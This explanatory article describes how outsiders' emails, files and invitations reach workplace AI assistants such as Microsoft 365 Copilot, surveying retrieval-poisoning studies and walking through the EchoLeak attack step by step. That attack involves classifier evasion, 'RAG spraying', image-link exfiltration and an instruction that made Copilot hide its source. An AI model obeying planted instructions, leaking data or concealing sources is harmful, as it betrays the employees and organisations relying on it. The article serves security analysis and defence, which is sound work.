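# How outsiders get text into the knowledge bases of workplace AI assistants

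## What counts as an outsider's write path into a workplace assistant?

A workplace AI assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Google's Gemini Enterprise, answers employees' questions from their organisation's own mail, files, chats and calendars. When an employee types a question in ordinary language, the assistant searches the material that employee can open and writes an answer from what it finds. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that over 10,000 businesses had built Copilot into their work by mid-2024.

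Much of that material comes from people outside the organisation. Suppliers send email, clients share documents, contractors join chat channels as guests, and near-strangers send meeting invitations. Here, an outsider is a person or system with no account in the organisation, or only a guest account. Outsiders usually have no permission to edit anything the company would call its knowledge base, but their words can still appear in the assistant's answers.

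For example, a supplier emails an employee in purchasing and mentions that its payment terms are 30 days from invoice. Six weeks later, the employee has forgotten the email and asks the assistant what the supplier's payment terms are. The assistant answers "30 days". It is working as intended, but its answer relies on a sentence that the supplier wrote and that nobody at the company decided to add to the knowledge base.

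### From an email to an answer

Engineers call the underlying method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A language model is trained on a broad body of text that does not include a particular company's contracts, so the system first finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, the text the model uses to write its reply.

Microsoft says Copilot answers from work data that includes emails, files, chats and meetings. Google Cloud's *Connect a third-party data source* lists Gmail, Google Chat, Google Drive and Google Calendar among the sources a company can connect to Gemini Enterprise, so one assistant may read all four.

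Next the system cuts each item into passages, called chunks, and stores them in a searchable index of the organisation's content. In the supplier's email, the paragraph on payment terms might form one chunk and the opening pleasantries another. Besides the words, the index can hold a vector for each chunk, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks on similar subjects have similar vectors. In its documentation of Copilot's index, Microsoft gives the example of an employee looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed".

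When the employee asks a question, the system compares it with the index and fetches the closest matches, leaving out anything the employee doesn't have permission to read. For example, the Copilot Retrieval API, an interface that lets developers query Copilot's index for files and connected sources, returns up to 25 results per query. It scores extracts from 0 to 1 by how closely their vectors match the question's. Microsoft advises developers to pass every returned extract to the model, and no person reviews the extracts first.

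Finally, the model receives the employee's question and the retrieved chunks, including the supplier's sentence, in a single block of text and writes its answer. As the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" (the word fragments that a model processes).

### Stored indexes and live searches

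Some assistants search certain sources directly instead of indexing them first. Google Cloud distinguishes ingestion, which copies data into Gemini Enterprise's index, from federation, which retrieves it directly from the source. Ingestion can improve search quality but takes more storage and time. Gemini Enterprise uses federation for Gmail. According to Google Cloud's set-up guide, it sends the employee's query to Gmail's search interface and combines the results with those from other sources. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* makes the same distinction between "synced" connectors, which index outside data, and "federated" ones, which fetch it when the user asks a question. Google Calendar is on the federated list.

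An outsider's text can also reach the model through a live source, even though it never enters an index. A live search of the mailbox finds the supplier's email too, and the model receives the same paragraph about payment terms. Indexed and live sources both count here because the outsider's text ends up in the prompt either way.

A live search stops finding an email once it is deleted, but a stored copy can outlast the original. Gemini Enterprise routinely updates an ingested source every three hours by default. According to Google Cloud, this update picks up new and changed items but not deletions. Those wait for a full synchronisation, which administrators can schedule as rarely as every seven days. The assistant may therefore keep retrieving a malicious document for several days after the company deletes it from a connected source.

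Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Copilot's semantic index covers email. One passage says a personal index that includes emails will come "in time", but a table on the same page already lists the user's mailbox as supported. The discrepancy hardly matters for the employee in purchasing, because Microsoft names email as a source for Copilot's answers either way.

### Delivering is enough

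A write path is any route by which someone's text comes to be read by a workplace assistant, whether or not that person may edit the knowledge base. Writing in a company wiki or help centre requires an editor's account, so an administrator can list everyone who can change its contents. Many more people can get text to an assistant, because it also reads items that arrived without any editor's approval.

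The supplier has a write path without needing a login, because the mail server accepts the supplier's email and the assistant's search covers the mailbox. Microsoft enables semantic indexing automatically, and administrators can't disable it, though they can exclude particular SharePoint sites (SharePoint is Microsoft's store for shared company files) and restrict content through data-loss-prevention policies.

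Reddy and Gujral describe a real vulnerability in Copilot that an attacker in this position could exploit. The attacker cannot query Copilot and has no insider access, but can send an email or a document to the organisation. The employee who receives it does not need to act on it, only to use Copilot later for normal work, such as summarising recent mail. Reddy and Gujral assume that the email gets past the spam filter, which is plausible for plain text with no malware attached.

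An outsider's text counts under this definition no matter who files it. Suppose the employee saves the supplier's price list to a shared SharePoint site. The supplier's words are now in a file uploaded by an employee, and they may appear in the assistant's answers to colleagues with access to the site, whereas the original email could reach only the mailbox it was sent to. Sharing by link has a narrower effect. Microsoft notes that a link that works for everyone in the organisation does not by itself add a file to the organisation-wide index; the file enters a person's own index when that person selects the link.

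Web pages and text that an employee pastes into a question would also fit the definition. Mail, chats, files and calendars should be treated separately because an outsider's text can remain there among the company's own records, where the person asking has less reason to think it came from outside.

| Channel | Who can deliver | What the recipient must do | What record of origin survives |
|---|---|---|---|
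| Email | Anyone with the employee's address | Nothing | Sender's address on the message |
| Chat | Guests and admitted outside contacts | Nothing, once the outsider is in | Poster's name on the message |
| Shared file | Anyone able to share or send one | Open the link or save the file | Author and uploader, who may differ |
| Calendar invitation | Usually anyone with the employee's address | Nothing or accept, depending on settings | Organiser's address on the event |

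The chat and calendar rows give only the general pattern. Administrators decide whether guests may join a channel, and calendar settings control whether a stranger's invitation goes straight onto the calendar. The last column describes the information an item carries in its own application. Each product's design determines whether the assistant keeps that information with each chunk as a provenance label (a machine-readable record of where the text came from) and shows it to the model. Copilot gives employees citations, which help those who check them.

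### False content and planted instructions

An outsider with a write path can do harm by being believed or by being obeyed.

Suppose the supplier's email gives the payment terms as 10 days when the contract says 30. The email contains no hidden text or other trick, but when an employee asks about the terms, the assistant retrieves the paragraph and gives the wrong answer. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) examines this kind of harm in Copilot. Its attacker wants a colleague to receive an answer containing false information about the business, or true information picked to fit a story. The name comes from the "confused deputy", a long-standing idea in computer security in which an untrusted party misuses a program that others trust. The attacker in *ConfusedPilot* is an employee, so the paper does not itself show that outsiders can get text in. It is still relevant to what happens once they do, because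 the model receives a false sentence in the same way whoever wrote it.

The other harm comes from instructions. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs data as a command. Most early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, showing that an attacker could plant instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve while serving somebody else. The model reads this material as data and may follow the instructions in it. Microsoft also calls this a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA, and gives hidden instructions in a SharePoint file as an example.

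The attack needs no special file type. A plain text file can carry an injection, and attackers can hide the wording from human readers, for instance as white text on a white background (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* attributes the problem to the AI's inability to tell user input from external content. If the supplier's email contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, that sentence reaches the model in the same prompt as the employee's question, and the model may act on it. It will not do so every time. Willison stresses that these systems behave differently from one run to the next, which also makes it hard to be confident that a protective instruction will work.

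When an assistant obeys an outsider's instruction, the consequences depend on what it can access and do. Microsoft describes both theft of the user's data and unintended actions taken with the user's credentials. An assistant that can send messages might send colleagues a phishing link, and the message would pass the usual checks for forged senders because it came from the employee's own account. The range of possible actions has been growing. Google Cloud dates Gemini Enterprise's ability to create calendar events to December 2025 and its ability to reply in Google Chat threads to May 2026.

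The two harms call for different defences. A filter that looks for instructions won't catch a false statement like "our payment terms are 10 days", because it contains no instruction and is the sort of sentence the assistant is meant to retrieve. Catching it requires checking the contract or judging whether a supplier's email should settle the question at all.

Greshake and colleagues warn that injected instructions can make a model give wrong summaries of other people's documents and emails. A supplier's email containing such instructions could in principle make the assistant misreport a competitor's quotation, even though the quotation itself is accurate and unchanged.

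### What data theft requires

Stealing data through an assistant takes more than a planted instruction. In June 2025 Willison named three conditions which together let an attacker do it, and called the combination the "lethal trifecta":

- the system has access to private data;
- it is exposed to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker controls;
- it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

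The purchasing employee's assistant meets the first condition because it is meant to read that employee's mail and files. The supplier's email meets the second. As Willison notes of tools that read email, an attacker can simply send the model instructions.

The third condition is an exfiltration channel, a route by which data leaves the organisation. The channel can be inconspicuous. Microsoft describes an answer containing an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and includes the stolen data. When the employee's browser loads the image, it sends the data to that server without a click. Data can also leave through a link that the employee clicks or a tool that writes to a public site.

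In almost all the cases Willison had collected by then, the vendor quickly fixed the problem, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. One would expect vendors to choose that fix, because an assistant cut off from private data would be of little use at work, and few companies could stop accepting mail from outside.

However, blocking the route by which data could leave does not prevent the harm from the wrong payment terms, which requires only the untrusted content. If the supplier's email also gives a new bank account and the employee pays into it because of the assistant's answer, the company loses the money through its ordinary payment system, without any data being stolen.

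## When does an outsider's text get retrieved for an employee's question?

The supplier's email with the wrong payment terms is now in the mailbox, but it changes an answer only if the assistant retrieves it when the employee asks a question. The assistant also searches the contract, the purchasing team's notes and everything else the employee can open. It may search many thousands of chunks and pass only a handful to the model, so most of what outsiders send has no effect on any given answer.

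### How the system ranks chunks

Vector search usually measures how well a chunk matches the question by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between their two vectors and ignores the vectors' lengths:

$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\| \, \|d\|}$$

Here $q$ is the question's vector and $d$ is the chunk's. The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1.

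Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question about payment terms has the vector (3, 4), the supplier's email (4, 3), the contract (5, 12) and the canteen menu (4, −3). The email scores 24/25, or 0.96. The contract scores 63/65, about 0.97, and the menu scores 0.

The system then keeps the $k$ highest-scoring chunks, a step called top-k selection. If $k$ is 1, the model receives only the contract. If $k$ is 2, it also receives the supplier's email. An outsider's chunk can therefore be retrieved without being the best match in the index. It only has to score higher than the company's own $k$-th best chunk. Researchers often set $k$ at 5 or 10, but the Copilot Retrieval API can return more chunks than that.

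Keyword search looks for the words in the question. BM25, the standard formula, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones and adjusts for the length of the chunk. The supplier's emails therefore tend to rank high when a question names the supplier, because the name is probably rare in the company's index and appears in every email the supplier sends.

Many systems use both methods. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a research review, describes this hybrid search as the mainstream approach. *VDGR-RAG* (2026), a paper on searching company documents, describes a typical sequence in which the system runs both searches, merges the two lists, reorders the merged list with a second model and keeps the top chunks. A common way to merge the lists, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the search scores and gives each chunk points for its position in each list.

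The second model, called a reranker, reads the question and a chunk together. This takes longer than comparing two stored vectors, so the system uses the reranker only on a shortlist. According to *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026), rerankers favour passages that make sense on their own and answer the question directly. "Our payment terms are 10 days from invoice" fits that description even if it is false.

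### Thin coverage and recent dates

Whether an outsider's text gets retrieved depends heavily on what else the index holds about the subject. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, call this "corpus competition". They set $k$ at 5, so they measured competition by the similarity score of the fifth-best legitimate document, which the outsider's text had to beat. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts, that score averaged about 0.64 and their attack always reached the top five. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and 0.82 where it failed. The size of a collection made no visible difference, and one with 5.4 million documents was about as easy to attack as a far smaller one.

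A company may have thousands of documents about its main product, but its only documents about a supplier it took on last month may be that supplier's own emails. If an employee asks about the supplier, the assistant has little else to retrieve. This is probably common for questions on which a supplier would want to mislead, because outsiders are often the main source of information about themselves.

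A recent date can help too. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven language models rerank 100 passages per question, before and after adding invented publication dates. They dated the lowest-ranked passage 2025 and made each passage above it a year older, back to 1926 for the top one. All seven models moved newer passages up. The average date in the top ten shifted by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the test collection, and one passage moved 95 places.

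The average shift is modest compared with the 99-year spread of dates, and most passages moved only a few places. Fang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, but not a workplace assistant. The effect would matter most when passages are similarly relevant. In pairs that human judges had rated equally relevant, adding dates reversed up to 25% of the models' preferences on average. An email always has a date, and the supplier's latest one will usually be newer than the contract. Favouring the email is often sensible, because payment terms change.

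### Five false texts per question

Much early research on planted instructions assumed that the model would see the attacker's text. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) does not make that assumption. Its attacker picks a question and a false answer, then has to plant text that the system will retrieve for that question and that will lead the model to the false answer.

Each text in the attack had two parts. The first was the target question, copied word for word so that the search system would rate the text a close match when someone asked that question. A language model wrote the second part, a false passage of about 30 words, such as one claiming that Tim Cook had left Apple to run OpenAI. This version of the attack needs no access to the search system's internals.

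Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions on each of three public collections, adding five such texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack produced the false answer for 97% of questions on Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), 99% on HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% on MS MARCO (8.8 million).

Those rates depend heavily on how many texts the system retrieved and how many the attacker supplied. Both numbers were five, so the retrieved texts were usually all false, with no genuine text to contradict them. When the system retrieved 50 texts instead, success on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high given that at least 45 of the 50 were genuine.

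One of their comparison tests, which is closer to the case of the supplier's email, left out the copied question and inserted only the false passages. The system still retrieved 48% of these passages on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 36% on MS MARCO, and the model gave the false answer to 69%, 100% and 57% of the questions, respectively. A plain false statement on the right subject can evidently be retrieved and lead the model to give the false answer without any tuning to the search system, at least when the attacker supplies five versions of it.

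### Attacks with a single item

Later researchers cut the number of inserted texts to one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses one text per question to make the attack more feasible and harder to notice, and reports better results than earlier attacks. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses the same limit. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues for this limit because an attacker may manage to edit one public paragraph or one entry in an internal knowledge base, but can't count on placing several coordinated documents.

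That reasoning applies better to a wiki than to a mailbox. A supplier can send five emails almost as easily as one, so the five-text results are still relevant to email, although someone is more likely to notice five similar messages.

Chang and colleagues ran the test closest to how a workplace assistant is used. They used real email from Enron, the American energy company whose messages became public after its collapse, and chose a user with more than 50 sent and received emails. A language model wrote ten questions that this user might often ask, and the researchers added one malicious email for each question. AI agents that could search the mailbox and send messages then answered the questions.

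Planted instructions are rarely retrieved without help. In tests across 11 public collections, an ordinary injected instruction never reached the top five results. But that instruction was a general order to answer "Yes" and contained nothing about the subject of the question. The false passages in *PoisonedRAG* were about the subject, and many of them were retrieved.

Chang and colleagues put a short string of words in front of the instruction to get it retrieved. An automated search chose the string to bring the text's vector close to the question's, at a cost of about $0.21 per question on OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into vectors. In the Enron tests, a ten-token string put the malicious email in the top five results 98% to 100% of the time. Copying the question into the email, as Zou and colleagues had done, worked equally well in most of the tests. But for one long instruction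 unrelated to the user's subject, copying the question succeeded only 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini, because the agents often reworded the question before searching and the copied wording no longer matched.

Agents did not always follow the malicious email's instructions after it was retrieved. With the email in its context, a single GPT-4o agent sent phishing links to the user's contacts in over 90% of trials but ran the attacker's code in no more than 4%. A system of several cooperating agents ran the code in up to 80% of trials. The test was small, with ten questions from one mailbox, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these rates may be out of date. The retrieval result is less likely to be out of date because it depends on the embedding model, but Chang and colleagues tested only vector search, not hybrid search or reranking.

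*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) also used one planted document per question, but required it to read fluently so that it would not stand out as gibberish. The document reached the top ten results for 84.6% of questions on a subset of Natural Questions and 81.3% on MS MARCO. The model gave the attacker's answer for 57.5% and 54.8% of questions, respectively. In a sampled test on a much larger collection of 21 million passages, the document reached the top ten 74.2% of the time.

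### What an outsider doesn't know

All of these single-item tests gave the attacker the question in advance, which a real outsider seldom has. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that privacy makes real users' questions hard to obtain. Guessing the wrong question can make the attack fail, because text aimed at one question is rarely retrieved for others. When Zou and colleagues tried 1,000 questions they had not targeted, the texts that used copied questions affected retrieval for only 0.3% of them.

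An outsider who doesn't know an employee's exact question can still guess some of its words, and a few may be enough to get a document retrieved. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the question the attacker knew. They took 162 long scientific questions, averaging about 11 significant words each, and planted five documents per question in a hybrid search system. When the documents contained two of the question's significant words, picked at random, at least one of the five reached the top ten results for 39.5% of questions, rising to 89.5% with four words.

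Workplace questions may be shorter, in which case guessing a few words correctly would cover nearly all of the question. "What are Acme's payment terms?" has three significant words, and Acme could guess all of them. A stranger trying to guess the wording of a question about an internal reorganisation would have much less to go on.

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) tested an attacker who knew the subject of the questions but not their exact wording. Using sample questions about one concept, they optimised a single passage that then appeared in the top ten results for over 65% of other questions about that concept. The attacker had full access to the embedding model's internals. Targeting questions on many different subjects at once was much harder and took many more passages. *Reproducing HotFlip* reports that attacks built from part of the document collection, without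 any sample questions, worked against some embedding models but barely affected others.

Whether optimised text gets retrieved also depends on which embedding model the company uses. When Chang and colleagues tuned their strings on a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family and tried them on OpenAI's, only 10% worked. Strings tuned on OpenAI's model did better, with an average success rate of 74% across the models tested. The researchers conclude that an attacker probably needs a good guess at the target's model to succeed. A supplier doesn't need to know the model if it simply writes about its own payment terms.

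The public test collections also differ from a company's index, which may contain three drafts of a contract, the signed version and a long email thread about all four. These overlapping documents may take up most of the top places and leave no room for the supplier's email. But if no other document covers the subject, the email may be more likely to be retrieved. None of these studies measured retrieval in a live company index, so their percentages don't measure how often an outsider's email would reach a real assistant.

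### An illustrative calculation

Even a modest chance of retrieval adds up over many questions. The figures here are illustrative, not measurements.

Suppose an outsider's item covers subjects that make up 24% of an employee's questions, and the system retrieves it for half of those. It then enters $0.24 \times 0.5 = 12\%$ of answers, in the sense that it is among the passages the model reads. The chance that it stays out of any one answer is 88%. If the employee asks 20 questions and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it enters at least one answer is

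$$1 - 0.88^{20} \approx 92\%$$

If the retrieval rate falls from 50% to 5%, the item enters 1.2% of answers, and the chance that it enters at least one of 20 answers is $1 - 0.988^{20}$, or about 21%. A tenfold cut in the retrieval rate therefore reduces this risk only about fourfold. Over 100 questions, the chance is about 70%.

The 92% figure assumes that the item's retrieval for one question is independent of its retrieval for the others, which favours the attacker. Retrieval may instead depend on whether an optimised string suits the company's embedding model, in which case the item does well on all its subjects or on none. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the item still enters 12% of answers on average, but its chance of entering at least one of 20 answers falls to about 50%.

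The 24% is also a high estimate. An email about one supplier's payment terms might be relevant to one question in a hundred. To reach 24%, an item would have to cover many subjects, like the broad-coverage email in EchoLeak. The supplier with the false terms doesn't need such broad coverage, because the terms only have to appear in one answer at the right moment.

### Changing the ranking as a defence

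Hybrid search, which combines BM25 with vector search, stops some attacks but not others. In the tests reported in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), it blocked every attack that used a pair of documents tuned mathematically against the vector search. Sung and colleagues also used a hybrid system, but their attacker copied the question. One planted document was enough to reach the top ten for every question in their SciFact collection and for 88.9% in NFCorpus. Copying probably worked because a copied question matches in both words and meaning, whereas a tuned string matches only in the vectors.

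Planted text is even harder to get retrieved when the system cuts documents into chunks and reranks them. Nie and colleagues found that many existing attacks lost much of their effect at these stages, partly because chunking splits up the text that made the whole document a good match. When planted documents made by the *PoisonedRAG* method were cut into small chunks, the best chunk kept a median of 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. For their own attack, which makes each chunk relevant by itself, the figure was 81%. Chunking is less of an obstacle for a short email, which may fit in a single chunk.

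Rewording the employee's question before the search helps a little against these attacks. It reduced the success of Zou and colleagues' attack from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Chang and colleagues found a similarly small drop in retrieval on most collections, and reversed it by tuning their text against several wordings at once.

Sung and colleagues tried a filter that rejects any document containing too many of the question's words. When set to reject near-complete copies of the question, it removed all of them and did little harm to ordinary searches on SciFact. On NFCorpus, it halved the quality of ordinary results, from 0.267 to 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1. NFCorpus questions average only two or three significant words, so a genuine answer often contains all of them and is rejected. The filter would also reject the contract that answers "Acme payment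 terms", because the contract contains all three words. They also tried reranking for variety, which pushes down near-duplicates, but this did not change the share of questions that retrieved a planted document.

Combining several measures works better. Qian combined defences at the retrieval and answering stages and cut the rate of attacker-chosen answers to 25.6%, but the system took six times as long to respond, which is hard to justify for routine questions. Partial reductions also help less than they appear to. In the illustrative calculation, halving the retrieval rate from 50% to 25% still leaves a 71% chance that the item enters at least one of 20 answers.

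Changes to the ranking work best against odd text, such as a meaningless string or a passage that repeats the question. They do little against the supplier's email, which is an ordinary message on the subject the employee asked about. A company could rank outsiders' items lower because of their source, but ranking by relevance alone would not do this.

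## How does inbound email reach the assistant, and what did EchoLeak show?

The assistant can use the supplier's email in an answer only if the email is somewhere it searches. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, so the email only has to arrive there. Microsoft says it indexes documents that users create "in near real-time" in the mailbox, but gives no separate timing for mail they receive. New files on shared SharePoint sites become searchable only after a daily update, so an email may be searchable sooner.

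Copilot also draws on Microsoft Graph, the service Microsoft's applications use to reach an organisation's data. Microsoft says Graph's message search covers the bodies and attachments of messages in the user's own mailbox and sorts the results by date received, newest first. The documentation doesn't establish whether Copilot keeps that order, but if it does, the supplier's latest email would appear ahead of older ones.

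Some features process mail before the employee asks anything. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook*, updated in February 2026, describes one that reviews each email as it arrives, gives it a high, normal or low priority and explains why. Copilot can also search more employees' mail than before. Microsoft announced that Copilot Chat in Outlook, which could read only a single email thread for people without a paid Copilot licence, would read their whole inbox and calendar.

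Microsoft's documentation conflicts on which mailboxes Copilot can search. Its indexing page and the February 2026 FAQ both limit Copilot to the employee's own primary mailbox. Another version of the FAQ adds shared and delegated mailboxes, and also archives when the employee searches from Outlook's search bar. *Can Microsoft 365 Copilot Access Archive Mailboxes?*, from the independent site Office 365 IT Pros, reports that Copilot can find and use archived items. Shared mailboxes matter most because a company often publishes the address of its accounts or enquiries mailbox and receives a lot of mail from strangers there. An administrator would do better to test which mailboxes Copilot can search than to rely on any one page.

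According to both versions of the FAQ, Copilot can't read email encrypted with S/MIME or Double Key Encryption. This does little to block attacks, because an attacker has no reason to encrypt a planted message this way. It does keep the contents of these encrypted emails out of Copilot's answers, so an attacker can't use those answers to steal them.

### Attachments, junk mail and deleted mail

An outsider can put text in an attachment as well as in the message. Microsoft's *Email attachment summarization (Classic Attachments)* (2025) lists Word, Excel, PowerPoint, PDF, plain text, JSON and XML as the attachment types that Copilot Chat can read together with the email. ZIP archives were not indexed in January 2024, according to a Microsoft employee's reply on an event page posted by Sarah_Gilbert (2024). Copilot Notebooks, where employees collect sources for a project, accept emails but not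 their attachments, according to a copy of a Microsoft notice in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. A PDF price list attached to a supplier's email could therefore inform an answer in Copilot Chat but not in a notebook.

Microsoft's indexing page and Outlook FAQ don't cover junk mail, and the only available evidence is an informal test described on Microsoft's community forum. In *Does CoPilot 365 read "blocked" emails, spam, etc.?*, mike_lenart_ma (2024) asked whether Copilot could exclude spam. Another user replied that Copilot could summarise a message in the junk folder but couldn't draft a response until he moved the message elsewhere. The test doesn't show whether junk mail can turn up in ordinary answers, because summarising a message the user has pointed to is easier than finding it in response to an unrelated question.

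Deleted mail is no better documented. SharePoint Europe's *Mastering Data Management for Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that Deleted Items sits in the same folder tree as the Inbox, which makes it plausible that a mailbox search covers both until the employee empties Deleted Items. An employee who replies to the supplier usually quotes the original message, so its text can remain in Sent Items after the original is gone.

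Companies that build their own Copilot agents have more control, depending on the tool. Microsoft says that an agent built in Agent Builder, the simpler tool, uses the entire mailbox if it has access to email, and that its maker can't narrow this. Microsoft's documentation says that developers who write the agent's configuration file themselves can restrict it to named folders. Restricting an agent to the Inbox would exclude junk and deleted mail but still include the supplier's email.

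Google's Gemini Enterprise, which searches Gmail live, can reach only the messages that Gmail's own search returns at that moment.

### How EchoLeak worked

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a way to steal data through this ordinary access to email. Aim Security, an AI security start-up, disclosed it in June 2025. Ravia (2025), who led the company's research team, Aim Labs (now part of the security company Cato), gives a first-hand account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated before they had a complete attack.

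The attack began with an email, which could come from any outside address. Microsoft's classifiers, which are trained to detect cross-prompt injection, should have kept the planted instructions from reaching Copilot's language model. Aim got past them by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, without mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Business email is full of requests to the reader, so a classifier strict enough to catch this one would probably also block a lot of legitimate mail. Ravia adds that good training data is scarce because few collections of real injection attempts exist.

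Aim then had to get the email retrieved without knowing what the employee would ask. Ravia describes two ways to do this, which he calls "RAG spraying". An attacker can send many emails, or one very long email that the system will cut into many chunks. Aim chose the long email. Each part had a heading on a common workplace subject, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. If an employee asked about taking leave, Copilot could retrieve the part about leave. Copilot's permission check did not block the email, because employees are allowed to read their own mail.

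The retrieved text instructed the model to choose the most sensitive information in its prompt and put it into a web address. Ravia names no separate control at this stage. After the classifiers let the email through, the outcome depended on how the model treated an outsider's text, and it followed the instructions.

Two further controls should have kept the data from leaving. The first was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Markdown, the notation Copilot used to format its answers, has several ways to write a link, and the filter missed some of them. This gave Aim a working attack, but the employee had to click the link. The filter had the same gap for images, so Aim removed the need for a click by using an image, which the browser loads automatically.

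The second control was a Content Security Policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on it, so the researchers looked for a permitted Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They found another in Microsoft Teams that didn't require this. The browser sent the request to the Teams service, which passed it, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server.

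The malicious email also included an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot left the email out of its references, which might otherwise have led the employee to it afterwards.

The attack was "zero-click", but in Ravia's account it still depended on the employee asking Copilot a question that retrieved the email. Some press coverage was unclear about this. Goldman (2025), for example, wrote in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Copilot reads the message because it scans a user's emails in the background.

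Much of the attack had a precedent in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a vulnerability found in February 2024, nearly a year before EchoLeak. A phishing email carried the instructions, Copilot automatically searched the inbox for sensitive information, and its answer contained a link with the data hidden in invisible characters. The employee had to click the link for the data to leak. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in July 2024.

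### Disclosure, severity and fix

Aim found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft's Security Response Center. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim withheld its research until the fix was complete. Gruss considered five months very long for such a flaw, and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty and the time needed to involve the right teams at Microsoft. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft reserved the flaw's catalogue number on 9 April and published the entry on 11 June, the day Aim disclosed the flaw publicly.

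EchoLeak has two official severity scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft, which scores vulnerabilities in its own products, gave it 9.3, or "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, or "high", as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) dates the NVD score to 10 July, a month after the disclosure.

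Microsoft and the NVD both rated the attack as easy to carry out over a network, with no account and no action by the victim, and both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft also judged that the flaw could affect resources beyond the vulnerable component and could cause a limited loss of integrity, meaning unauthorised changes to data. The NVD recorded neither. Under the scoring formula, the first judgement alone raises the NVD's 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the second gives Microsoft's 9.3.

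Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could apply the fix without customers installing anything. In the statement Goldman quotes, a spokesperson said the company had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence, but did not say which of the bypassed controls it had changed.

Microsoft also said that no customers were affected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to its disclosure, the company found no exploitation in the wild. Aim knew of no affected customers either. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk until recently, but that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted them. The spokesperson's statement to Goldman doesn't explain how Microsoft established that its customers were unaffected. An employee would have struggled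 to notice an attack that required no click and left its source out of the answer, so the assurance depends largely on Microsoft's own records.

### What Aim demonstrated and what it inferred

Aim demonstrated the whole attack in controlled tests, from the incoming email to a request that carried data to a server Aim controlled. Microsoft's catalogue entry and fix confirm the vulnerability. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the long email for questions on various topics, and that the attack worked in both single questions and longer conversations.

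However, he does not report a success rate, how many questions the team tried, or how much other mail was in the test mailbox. EchoLeak shows that a real workplace assistant could retrieve an outsider's email, which the laboratory studies of retrieval did not show, but it does not show how often this would happen in a busy mailbox.

Ravia acknowledges that his explanation of why the long email worked is partly a guess, because the team didn't know whether Copilot used vector search or which embedding model it used. In a side experiment with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the researchers found that changing a few characters in a text could lower its cosine similarity to the original to 0.7. The model gave a higher score to two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science. An attacker could in theory use such changes to spread copies of one instruction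 across many subjects, but EchoLeak used plain headings instead.

Some of Aim's broader claims go beyond what the tests showed. Ravia writes that the attack completely compromised the integrity of Copilot's data, but the steps he describes read data and sent it out without altering any company record. He also writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. That may be true, but a company that had excluded its payroll site from Copilot's index would presumably have exposed less data. The attack could reach only what the model had in its context, including the chat history and any documents retrieved for the conversation. This could be very sensitive, but it was not everything the employee could open.

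Aim also concluded that other assistants with similar designs might be vulnerable. It did not test them in this research, though later disclosures support the general concern.

### Does "LLM scope violation" add anything?

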